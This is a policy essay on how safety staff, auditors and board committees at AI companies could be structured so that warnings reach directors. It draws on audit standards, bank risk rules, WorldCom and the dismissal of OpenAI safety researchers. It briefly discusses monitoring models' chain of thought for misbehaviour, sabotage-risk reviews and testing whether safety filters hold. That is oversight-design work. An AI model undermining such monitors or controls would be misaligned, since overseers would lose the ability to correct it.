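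Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which an employee heads the audit function and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. That employee can keep the most sensitive material within the internal team. A company can also change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, moved to co-sourcing and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI company could do the same, although a leak of the files that make up a powerful model would be much harder to contain than a leak of a young bank's audit papers.

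What the auditors may see matters at least as much as who employs them. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, and in the opening case each would let an auditor answer a different question:

- **Structural information**, such as safety policies and organisation charts, would show who should have made the decision.
- **Procedural information**, such as internal reports and the design of controls, would show the executive's argument for relying on the filter.
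- **Operational information**, such as staff interviews and the output of internal tests, would let the auditor hear from the researcher and compare her account with what the directors received.
- **Technical information**, such as logs, code and model evaluations, would let the auditor check whether the filter actually stops the dangerous answers.

An auditor who sees only policies and reports could confirm that everyone followed the process and still miss that a filter doesn't work. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies but did not patch known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017. More access raises the risk of a leak, so companies tend to limit it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive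 evidence directly.

Speed is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks, or roughly 40–50% of that interval. Of the options they describe, only continuous auditing, in which software checks controls in near real time, would reliably fit into two weeks. It needs a large upfront investment, and someone still has to interpret any alarm.

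### What AI companies have promised

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something close to an assurance function. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company that signs the code must decide and document who will assess whether it adequately identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models). The results must go to the board or an equivalent governing body. But the company chooses how to organise and staff the work, so the person who reports to the directors could still depend on the chief executive for their job.

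The White House followed with a broader but looser promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
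2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is important because it gives the committee reports from the people who run the controls as well as from those who check them, so a director could compare the two and ask why they differ. However, the four layers cover only who receives findings, which is one part of a functional reporting line. They don't settle who appoints, dismisses or pays the internal team.

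The team's job is also unclear. Mascellino writes that the team checks that the company fixes problems, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the team fixes them itself. If the team both repairs a filter and tells the directors that the filter works, it is reviewing its own work, and the committee would have to rely on the outside auditor for an independent opinion.

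Nobody can enforce the Accord, which Trump called morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no detailed standard for what the auditors must test. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that its commitments go little further than what leading companies had already promised. That seems right for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety committees on their boards. It seems less true of Google, Meta and xAI, whose published rules in 2025 mostly left safety decisions to managers and internal councils. For those three, a committee of independent directors that hears from the testers would be a real change.

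On 3 December 2026, the signatories met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment about the board, saying they "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by the same January date to review compliance with the Accord.

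Under these deadlines, a company can choose its internal team and its auditor a month before the committee has to meet. If the committee does not exist yet, executives will probably pick the people who will report on them. The directors could replace the team's head later, but they would first have to question an appointment that management had just made.

### Five designs for the same two weeks

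The proposals and promises suggest five ways to connect safety staff to an oversight body. The table shows what would probably happen under each in the opening case, where an executive trusts an existing filter to contain the danger. The timings are estimates because nobody has tried these designs side by side.

| Design | Who tells the directors | How soon | Who tells them whether the filter works |
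|---|---|---|---|
| Whole safety team under the board | Head of safety | Same day | The department that runs the filter |
| Small assurance team under the board | Assurance team, if it learns of the finding | Within days | Assurance team |
| Safety head with two reporting lines | Safety head | Same day, if she chooses | Safety head, who helped to plan the safeguards |
| Staff employed by the committee | The committee's staff, if they can see test results | Within days | The committee's staff, as far as their access allows |
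| Escalation channel only | The researcher | Same day, if she uses it | Nobody in particular |

Moving the whole safety team under the board would change a company the most. The head of safety would send her report straight to the committee, so no product executive could soften it. But she would also be in charge of safeguards such as filters, so the directors would get an opinion from people judging their own work. Part-time directors would also have to settle the budget, hiring and research plans of a large department, which would make them its managers and leave nobody independent to oversee it. Caputo's plan is milder. It would protect the groups that assess risk but does not propose moving everyone who builds safeguards.

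A small assurance team avoids that conflict as long as it stays out of the design of safeguards. It would have difficulty learning of problems in time, because the evaluation team still reports to management. The company could solve much of this by letting an auditor attend every release review and read the test reports when the SAG or its equivalent gets them. Two auditors might then rerun the failed tests with the filter switched on and tell the directors within a week whether the executive's claim is correct. This check would be much narrower than a full audit, but it would answer the question the directors have to decide.

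With two reporting lines, the head of safety reports functionally to the board committee and administratively to the chief executive. She keeps her place in launch discussions and can send safety findings directly to the directors. But she needs the chief executive's goodwill to get computing power for next year's tests, which gives her a reason to save her warnings for the worst cases. The researchers who make the findings cannot report to the committee directly, so the head of safety can now cut a finding down to one sentence before the directors see it.

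Caputo, Schuett, and Gomez and colleagues do not work out how a board committee could employ its own staff. The committee might hire two or three technical advisers, set their pay and dismiss them without asking management. The advisers would read what the company sends, tell the directors what is missing and suggest questions, but would not run a programme of checks as auditors do. They would need access to the test results to spot the gap between the researcher's report and the one-line summary in the board papers.

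An escalation channel is the easiest design to set up. The company gives every safety employee the right to contact the committee's chair, and in the opening case the researcher does so that afternoon. But she has to decide alone that her finding is serious enough, knowing that her manager disagrees and may find out she contacted the chair. The chair then hears from a worried researcher and a confident executive and has no way to tell who is right. Most of the time nobody uses the channel, and the directors can't tell whether that is because there are no problems or because people are afraid to report them.

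A small assurance team with an escalation channel is probably the best choice for this case. The researcher can report a problem at once, and the directors have someone who can check the report. The rest of the safety staff can stay where they are. If a company will not accept an assurance team, staff employed by the committee would be a reasonable substitute, provided they can see the underlying tests.

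A trust could receive the findings instead of a committee, but it would be slower to act on them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of the directors, but it can't hold back a model. Stokel-Walker quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who found no explicit rule in the company's share prospectus requiring a decision to hold back a model to go to the board.

The trust could also lose a dispute over a release if founders and employees allied against it, as the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita warns in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). According to NPR, dissolving the trust would take the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, which could hardly happen within two weeks. But the possibility may make trustees slower to oppose a release. A trust therefore seems better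 suited to receiving a copy of the finding and later judging how the directors handled it.

### Objections to a direct line

#### Separation from the people who train models

People who check a model from outside the training team may know less about it and have less influence over how it turns out. A safety researcher who works beside the engineers hears about a strange result over lunch and can suggest a fix that afternoon. If she reports to the board, the engineers may not tell her about the result until they can explain it. Schuett expects some staff to find internal audit annoying, and a few to oppose it because they fear it will expose flaws in their work.

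One reply is to separate only the people who give the board an opinion and leave researchers and safeguard teams with the engineers. Auditors can also have a right to documents and meetings, although no rule can make colleagues share information informally. The objection is therefore strong against moving the whole safety team but much weaker against adding a few auditors. Those auditors would still need recent technical experience, and any who come from the safety team should not start by checking controls they just helped design.

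#### Directors who cannot judge the evidence

A report can reach the directors intact and still do little good if they don't understand it. The danger is greater at Anthropic, whose safety and risk committee has no AI researchers, than at OpenAI, where Kolter and Christiano can judge a test themselves. (Stokel-Walker describes Christiano as a non-voting observer of the business's board, whereas Axios had reported that he joined it.)

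An assurance team helps a board more than appointing extra experts does, because even a director who understands a test has little time to examine one. Directors can rely on the team's judgement of an evaluation if they have good reason to trust its auditors. Schuett recognises that the board then has to know whether the auditors' work is good, and he suggests that outsiders review its quality every two or three years. For a company that releases a major model several times a year, a first review after one year would make more sense.

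#### Friction

More checks mean slower releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, and that correcting them might have added weeks or months. Caputo adds that money and time spent on safety can delay the benefits of AI. He also notes that the law has been turning against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling, for much the same reason, which is that they hinder an executive who needs to act.

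Caputo answers that the comparison with government fails here because a president and an independent agency both serve the public, while an AI company's executives also serve its profits, so there is more reason to slow them down. Schuett argues that a delay can be in the company's own interest. Alphabet lost 9% of its share price, or $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives the argument only limited support, since the loss came from an embarrassing error that an audit of risk management might not have caught.

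How much friction an audit causes also depends on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues expect little friction from audits of who decides what, and a lot from audits of the model itself, because these can directly delay a release. A company could audit its decision rules every year and audit only the models that come close to a danger threshold.

Competition makes any delay more harmful to a developer, because a rival may release first. The Accord might reduce this pressure a little. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that these meetings could matter more than the rest of the document if they let the signatories cooperate without breaking antitrust law. Common standards for assurance would delay all six signatories by a similar amount, though developers outside the Accord could still move faster.

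#### Veto power and who gets appointed

Giving the head of safety a veto over releases could make executives listen to her, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to care who holds the job. Suppose a chief executive has to choose between a strict candidate, who would object to three releases in ten, and a lenient one, who would object to one in ten. Over ten releases, or about three years at one release every 110 days, choosing the strict candidate would mean two more awkward board meetings if the head of safety can only advise, but two fewer launches if she has a veto. With a veto, he will probably choose the lenient candidate, and the directors may then hear fewer honest warnings than they would have from a strict adviser without one.

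OpenAI's history offers some support for this argument. The board used its greatest power in 2023, and the directors who replaced it seemed to Caputo less worried about catastrophic harm. But leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which has no veto, so executives like to choose even those who only advise them. And Christiano, who says openly that the industry is not on track to control the danger, joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, almost a year after it gained the power to halt releases.

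One way to resist the pressure is to keep those who want the launch from making the appointment. Requiring the board to ratify the appointment would partly achieve this, and long staggered terms would make it harder to replace a whole group after one unwelcome decision. According to a Reuters report on its share filing, Anthropic plans staggered three-year terms for its directors, but only once most of its founders have gone. Someone must still choose the people who make the appointment. Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees of the LTBT, and Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

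Another option is for an assurance team to give the directors its opinion, with only the directors able to stop a release. Executives would then have less to gain from a compliant head of assurance, although they would have more reason to want compliant directors. It is better for that pressure to fall on the board, because state officials, shareholders and journalists can see who joins it, while hardly anyone outside the company would notice a change in who runs its evaluations.

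## How internal auditors and bank risk officers report to the board

Companies and banks have dealt for decades with executives who would prefer lenient auditors and risk officers. The usual solution is to have the auditor or risk officer report to two bosses, one in management and one on the board. Detailed rules govern this arrangement, and it had a well-known success at the telephone company WorldCom, but the evidence for it is more mixed than its supporters tend to admit.

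### The rules for a chief audit executive

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* set out how a chief audit executive, who heads a company's internal audit, should deal with the board. The current edition took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in Britain and Ireland.

The chief audit executive's authority comes from a charter that the board approves. It sets out what she may examine, whom she reports to and what support management must give her. She should have unrestricted access to the records, people and property she needs. At an AI company, a charter could give auditors the right to read every evaluation report and to test a model before release. An executive who then refused them access would be defying the board, which is riskier than refusing a colleague.

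The standards divide the main decisions as follows.

| Matter | Board | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Approves it | Says what it expects of internal audit |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves them | Helps to provide the resources |
| Appointment and removal | Authorises them | Gives its view |
| Performance review and pay | Gives its view | Runs the process |
| Outside review of the audit team | Approves the plan and gets the full results from the reviewer | Helps to set the scope |

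The IIA suggests that directors read candidates' résumés and take part in interviews, which would help address the concern that a board cannot reject a candidate it does not know. If the post falls vacant, the board should name a temporary replacement so that a chief executive cannot weaken the audit team just by leaving the job open.

Pay is the weak point in the head of audit's independence. A chief executive who cannot dismiss her may still have more say than the board in whether her salary rises. The previous edition of the standards counted board approval of her pay as part of functional reporting, so directors have less control under the newer edition. An AI company that wanted a full functional reporting line for its head of assurance would have to go beyond the current audit standards and require the board to approve that person's pay.

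The standards also list signs that independence is failing, such as management handing over information late, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the team cannot do its job. The chief audit executive must report such incidents to the board and confirm at least once a year that her team is still independent. If she disagrees with executives about a finding and the dispute could stop her from doing her job, she must give the board the facts so it can decide whether to step in.

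She should also tell the executives when she is meeting the directors privately, unless the meeting is about misconduct by an executive. This makes the direct line less hostile, but it also gives executives some warning, so the researcher in the opening case might find that her boss knew about her complaint before any director did.

Much of this depends on goodwill, because the IIA is a professional association and cannot force a board to act. Its standards place their requirements on the chief audit executive, and describe what the board and management should do as "essential conditions". If the directors won't meet one of those conditions, she must explain the likely harm and suggest alternatives. If they still refuse, she should record their reasons and share that record with the next outside reviewer, whose visit may be up to five years away.

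### How WorldCom's auditors reached the board

Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom and later wrote about it in her memoir *Extraordinary Circumstances* (2008). She reported to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, and also had a line to the board's audit committee, chaired by Max Bobbitt. Sullivan therefore supervised the people best placed to question his figures. Cooper's team mostly audited operations and left the accounts to an outside firm, Arthur Andersen.

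In early 2002, the head of WorldCom's wireless business complained to Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, that finance staff wanted to raise reported profit by using about $400 million he had set aside for unpaid customer bills. Arthur Andersen, the external auditor, saw no problem. Cooper took the matter to the audit committee anyway, and Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, angrily told her to stay out of it in future.

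She started looking at the accounts instead. In late May her colleagues Glyn Smith and Gene Morse found very large entries for capital spending with no paperwork behind them. When asked, finance staff called the entries "prepaid capacity", a phrase nobody could explain properly. WorldCom had been paying other telephone companies to carry its calls, which was an ordinary running cost. By recording part of that cost as investment, it could spread the expense over many years and report a much higher profit in the short term. The auditors did some of this work at night and copied the data in case somebody destroyed it.

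In June 2002, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. Cooper went to Bobbitt within days. KPMG, which had replaced Arthur Andersen as outside auditor, helped check the entries, and the audit committee then heard Sullivan's defence. On 25 June, WorldCom announced that it had dismissed Sullivan and had misstated more than $3.8 billion over five quarters. It filed for bankruptcy the next month, and investigators later put the total misstatement at about $11 billion.

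About two weeks passed between Sullivan's request for a delay and the announcement, which is as long as the researcher in the opening case has before the launch. The process could move that quickly because Cooper had a reporting line to the audit committee. Without it, her next step would have been to tell the chief executive that his finance chief was hiding something, or to go to the authorities.

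But the false entries had begun in 2001, so the reporting line was in place for more than a year before anyone used it to report them. Auditors can report only what they have found, and Cooper's team was not looking at the accounts for most of that time. Continuing after Sullivan's warning also took unusual nerve. WorldCom is good evidence that a direct line can work, but it is hard to judge from this case how often one does, because auditors who gave in to their finance chiefs did not write about it.

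### What US law took from the scandals

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month after WorldCom's announcement. Section 301 makes the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside accounting firm, which reports to the committee. Every committee member must be an independent director. The committee may hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting or auditing.

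The employee channel might have mattered at WorldCom, where some of the accountants who made the false entries had misgivings about them long before Cooper's team arrived. The rest of section 301 would have changed Cooper's position very little, because it protects the outside auditor from management but does not specify who appoints or dismisses the head of internal audit.

Stock exchanges add their own conditions. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, which the company may outsource to any firm except its outside auditor. The audit committee must meet periodically with the internal auditors without management, on the theory that people raise more problems when their bosses are absent. The committee and the outside auditor should also discuss the internal auditors' duties, budget and staffing. These requirements don't determine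 who can dismiss the head of internal audit.

The employee channel required by section 301 covers only accounting and auditing. An engineer at a listed AI company could use it to report a misrecorded invoice anonymously to the audit committee, but would have no such right to report a dangerous model. The company could extend the channel to safety at almost no extra cost, since the committee must run it anyway.

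Whether a listed company must have internal audit also depends on its exchange. The NYSE requires it even for companies with one controlling owner. Nasdaq has no such requirement, although Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes that many larger Nasdaq companies have an audit team. Anthropic's share filing relies on Nasdaq's rules for controlled companies. If Anthropic lists there, it can choose whether to have internal auditors.

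### The proposals to wait five years

In 2026 the NYSE asked for permission to give newly listed companies five years, instead of the current one, to set up internal audit. Dunshee (2026) reports in *IPOs* that the exchange wants the change because companies complain about having to build an audit team while they are still replacing accounting systems and hiring staff, and because it thinks new directors will design a better team once they have had time to study the business.

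Internal auditors objected to the NYSE proposal. CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* reported more than 100 comment letters by the 8 September deadline. Some opponents sent a form letter, which the SEC posted as *Letter Type A*, arguing that investors would face five years without any independent oversight of a company's internal controls. That is an exaggeration, because the company would still have an audit committee and an outside auditor. Internal auditors also have an obvious interest in a rule that creates jobs for them.

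The NYSE argues that investors can accept the delay because Sarbanes-Oxley now protects them in other ways, including, at some companies, a check by the outside auditor on whether internal controls work. The stronger objection is that in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US exchanges, proposed requiring that check at fewer companies. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* explains that a company would generally need the check only once it had at least $2 billion in publicly traded shares and had been filing public reports for 60 months. About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, though together they make up only about 6.5% of the market.

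A large AI company would pass the $2 billion mark on its first day of trading but would not count until it had filed reports for 60 months. If both proposals took effect, it could spend its first five years on the NYSE without an internal audit team or an outside opinion on its controls. Its executives would still have to certify the accounts and assess the controls, but the audit rules exist to supplement this kind of self-review.

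According to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026), the SEC has 45 days after official publication to act on the NYSE's request, or up to 90 if it extends its review. The first-year deadline matters more for AI than for most industries because a developer with one major release every 110 days would put out three models in a year and about sixteen in five.

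### The bank risk officer's two bosses

Large banks must give a similar double reporting line to their chief risk officer, who is part of management. She sets limits on the risks that traders and lenders may take, and monitors whether they keep to them. This puts her in the second line of defense, more like the head of an AI evaluation team than an internal auditor.

Section 252.33 of the US banking rules requires a large bank's chief risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The risk committee must be independent, have no other function, and receive the officer's reports at least quarterly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

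The double reporting line has so far survived the recent loosening of financial rules. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025) describes it as a requirement for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* still started at that threshold in September 2026, and a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations still included the same double line in February 2026.

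The bank rule requires the risk officer to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive but, unlike the audit standards, does not specify which decisions each boss makes. Its governance requirements for her cover pay and reporting, and they do not prevent the chief executive from dismissing her after she tells the committee that the bank is taking too much risk.

The rule also makes the chief risk officer responsible for both reporting weaknesses in risk management and resolving them promptly, so she reviews her own fixes. An AI company's internal team could be in the same position under the White House Accord.

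A US reporting rule for foreign banks would suit AI companies with subsidiaries abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the chief risk officer for a foreign bank's US business to work for the bank in the United States and to report to both a US risk committee and the global risk chief. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has directors who oversee risks for EU purposes. An equivalent rule would give those directors a safety officer in Ireland who reports to them and to the head of safety in California. The directors could then question that officer instead of depending on papers from headquarters.

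#### A bank that already had both

JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* uses the case to examine whether such committees and officers reduce risk. The London-based office that made the trades had its own chief risk officer and risk staff. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told senators that this office had misinformed the bank's senior management.

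The failure happened several levels below the board. Even if the bank's chief risk officer had had a perfect reporting line to the directors, they would have received whatever staff in London had told her office, including the mistakes. Something similar could happen at an AI company that gives its head of safety direct access to the board but lets each research group assess its own models. The loss suggests that the people who run the tests need a protected route to the board as much as their boss does. It doesn't show that risk officers are useless, because nobody can count the losses they prevented.

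### Studies of reporting lines

The best-known support for a direct reporting line to the board comes from the financial crisis. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared several hundred US banks in 2007 and 2008 on shareholders' returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or somebody else. Standard signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, mostly weren't associated with better results, and some were associated with worse ones.

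This finding is a correlation. A cautious board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer and avoid bad mortgages, in which case copying the reporting line would achieve little. Shareholder returns are also a less suitable measure for AI safety. They reflect a bank's own losses fairly well, but an AI company's share price could rise even as its model hurt many people outside the company.

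*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management between 1995 and 2010. The score reflected factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how her pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less tail risk, meaning exposure to rare but very large losses. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

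The time order makes it less likely that low risk produced the high scores. But more careful owners or managers at some banks could still explain both, so this evidence is also correlational. The score also measures rank and resources at least as much as the route a warning takes. A chief risk officer who is among the best-paid people at the bank will probably be listened to, whoever they formally report to.

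In one experiment, a direct reporting line to the audit committee made internal auditors more timid, the opposite of its purpose. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, gave about 170 experienced internal auditors written cases that varied the level of fraud risk and who would receive the report. When the risk was high, auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting it to the audit committee than to management. They also rated the risk lower when the committee would read the report.

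Because the researchers controlled who received the report, the study can support a causal claim, unlike the bank studies. But the setting was unrealistic, since the auditors were judging an invented company and no one's job was at stake. Fraud also usually implicates someone in management, which may make a report to the board feel like an accusation, whereas a safety finding often doesn't implicate anyone.

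Still, the finding is plausible. A warning to a manager can start a conversation, but the same warning to a board committee may bring lawyers, urgent meetings and a chief executive who wants to know who wrote it. If the warning is wrong, the auditor has to keep working with the people she alarmed. An AI safety researcher who finds one odd result two weeks before a launch might well keep it to herself until she is certain, which could be too late.

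The bank studies and the experiment can both be right. The banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample with the highest scores had risk officers with high rank and pay, who could give an unpopular warning and keep their jobs. The auditors in the experiment had to imagine giving one from a weaker position. This is a reason for an AI company to make reports to the committee routine. If the directors receive every evaluation report, sending one is not an accusation, and the researcher does not have to decide whether her finding is bad enough to justify the trouble.

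### What AI companies could copy

Most of the administrative rules would work at an AI company with few changes. A board could approve a charter and a budget for its assurance team, choose the team's head and require her to report any interference. It could also copy the rule that when a chief audit executive temporarily runs another activity, an independent third party must give assurance on that activity until 12 months after she hands it back. If the head of assurance at an AI company ran its filters for a few months, someone else would have to assess them during that time and for the next 12 months, or about three major releases.

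The NYSE's rules contain a model for staff employed by a board committee, which the proposals for AI companies lack. The committee that sets executives' pay may hire and oversee its own advisers, and it decides how much the company must provide to pay them. Before choosing an adviser, it must consider the adviser's ties to the company and its executives, including any company stock the adviser owns. If the same rules applied to safety committees, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hire two or three evaluators on these terms.

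Outside review would need more adjustment. The IIA does not accept two companies reviewing each other, because each would have a reason to be lenient, but it allows a rotation among three or more. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are enough for a rotation. However, they are direct competitors who guard their methods closely, and an evaluator from one would learn a lot by examining another's tests. Reviewers would see fewer secrets if they checked only whether each assurance team has proper access, staff and independence, and did not examine the models.

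AI companies cannot copy the settled rules that auditors apply. Under those rules, a fee for using another company's network this month is an expense of this month, and entries worth billions should have documents behind them, so Cooper did not have to persuade Bobbitt of a theory. KPMG could look at the same books and reach the same conclusion within days. Sullivan had to fit his defence to accounting rules that he had not written.

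Suppose instead that the researcher in the opening case runs 200 dangerous requests with the filter switched on and the model answers four of them. The executive may consider a 2% failure rate excellent. The researcher may reply that a determined user will keep trying, and that if each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give him about a 64% chance of getting an answer. Both describe the same result correctly. The directors have no accepted standard for choosing which view should decide the release, and a second evaluator might agree with either.

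A direct line to the board is less useful under these conditions, because directors receive an argument rather than an audit finding. Companies can narrow the gap by having the board approve the pass mark before the tests begin, as it does an audit plan. If the mark were at most one failure in 1,000 requests, an assurance team could rerun the test, report that the filter had failed, and leave the executive to ask the directors openly for an exception. Auditors can also check whether the company followed its own framework, for instance whether a Safeguards Report exists and whether anyone changed it after the testers signed it off.

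Neither check helps with a danger that nobody foresaw, because there would be no pass mark for it and no step in the framework to audit. The directors would have to decide whether to trust the researcher or the executive.

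## Who can dismiss safety staff, and what protects them

Directors deciding whether to trust the researcher will want to question her, and they can do so properly only while she works for the company. Once the executive dismisses her, she loses access to the model, her test logs and her colleagues, so she can repeat her warning but can't support it with new evidence.

The power to dismiss staff also affects them when nobody uses it. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of being dismissed each time she reports to the directors. If she sends four reports in a year, she has about a 19% chance of losing her job, while a colleague who sends none runs no such risk. Staff can therefore learn to avoid a reporting line that is otherwise good.

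This is why auditors treat approval of removals as part of a functional reporting line. None of the AI company rulebooks described so far requires a board committee to approve the dismissal of a safety researcher, so management decides, within the limits of employment law.

### What at-will employment allows

Most American employees work at will, which means that the employer can end the job at any time, for a good reason, a bad reason or none. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, section 2922 of the Labor Code makes this the default for any job without a fixed term. The company does not have to hold a hearing or explain itself in writing. (Google DeepMind's staff in London have more protection, because British law requires a fair reason once an employee has served a qualifying period.)

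California law forbids employers from dismissing someone for their race or religion, for refusing to break the law, or for reporting a suspected breach to the authorities or a superior. But the employee has to show that the forbidden reason played a part, and the company holds most of the evidence about why it acted. Safety staff face a further difficulty because much of what worries them is legal. For example, a model that answers four dangerous requests out of 200 may not break any law.

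### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Safety staff read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the paper urged companies to keep it readable.

In the summer of 2026, two projects brought Korbak and Balesni into close contact with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. METR was investigating the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's agreement, and Korbak was on the team that worked with METR. METR had contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted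 messaging app. The investigation's scope caused friction because Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal along these lines, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

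On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all held at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

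#### The two accounts

On 8 October the three published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information and point out that the article hurt their work on an agreement between companies. They write that they acted within the norms of the time, and that colleagues are now afraid to speak because nobody knows what is allowed.

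OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, and declined to discuss the individual cases further.

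What OpenAI told each researcher is known only from the researchers themselves.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
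| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI's comments to journalists do not quite match these reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to the communication with METR. Korbak says that communication was the only reason he heard. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. She also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Companies often say little in employment disputes because a detailed public accusation can lead to a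 lawsuit, so the vagueness is not evidence of a bad motive.

#### What can be established

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak inquiry, that Korbak used Signal for some of his work contacts, or that all three had argued for more readable models and more outside scrutiny. The dispute is about whether they gave confidential information to an outsider and whether their advocacy influenced OpenAI's decision. The three deny ever giving confidential information to an outsider, and Greenblatt denies passing secrets to The Information. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

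OpenAI has not disclosed what information it is referring to, who made the decision, or what happened to the other employees its investigators questioned. The last of these would be the most useful to know, because the claim of retaliation would be much stronger if some of those employees had also used disappearing messages, had never argued with management about METR, and kept their jobs.

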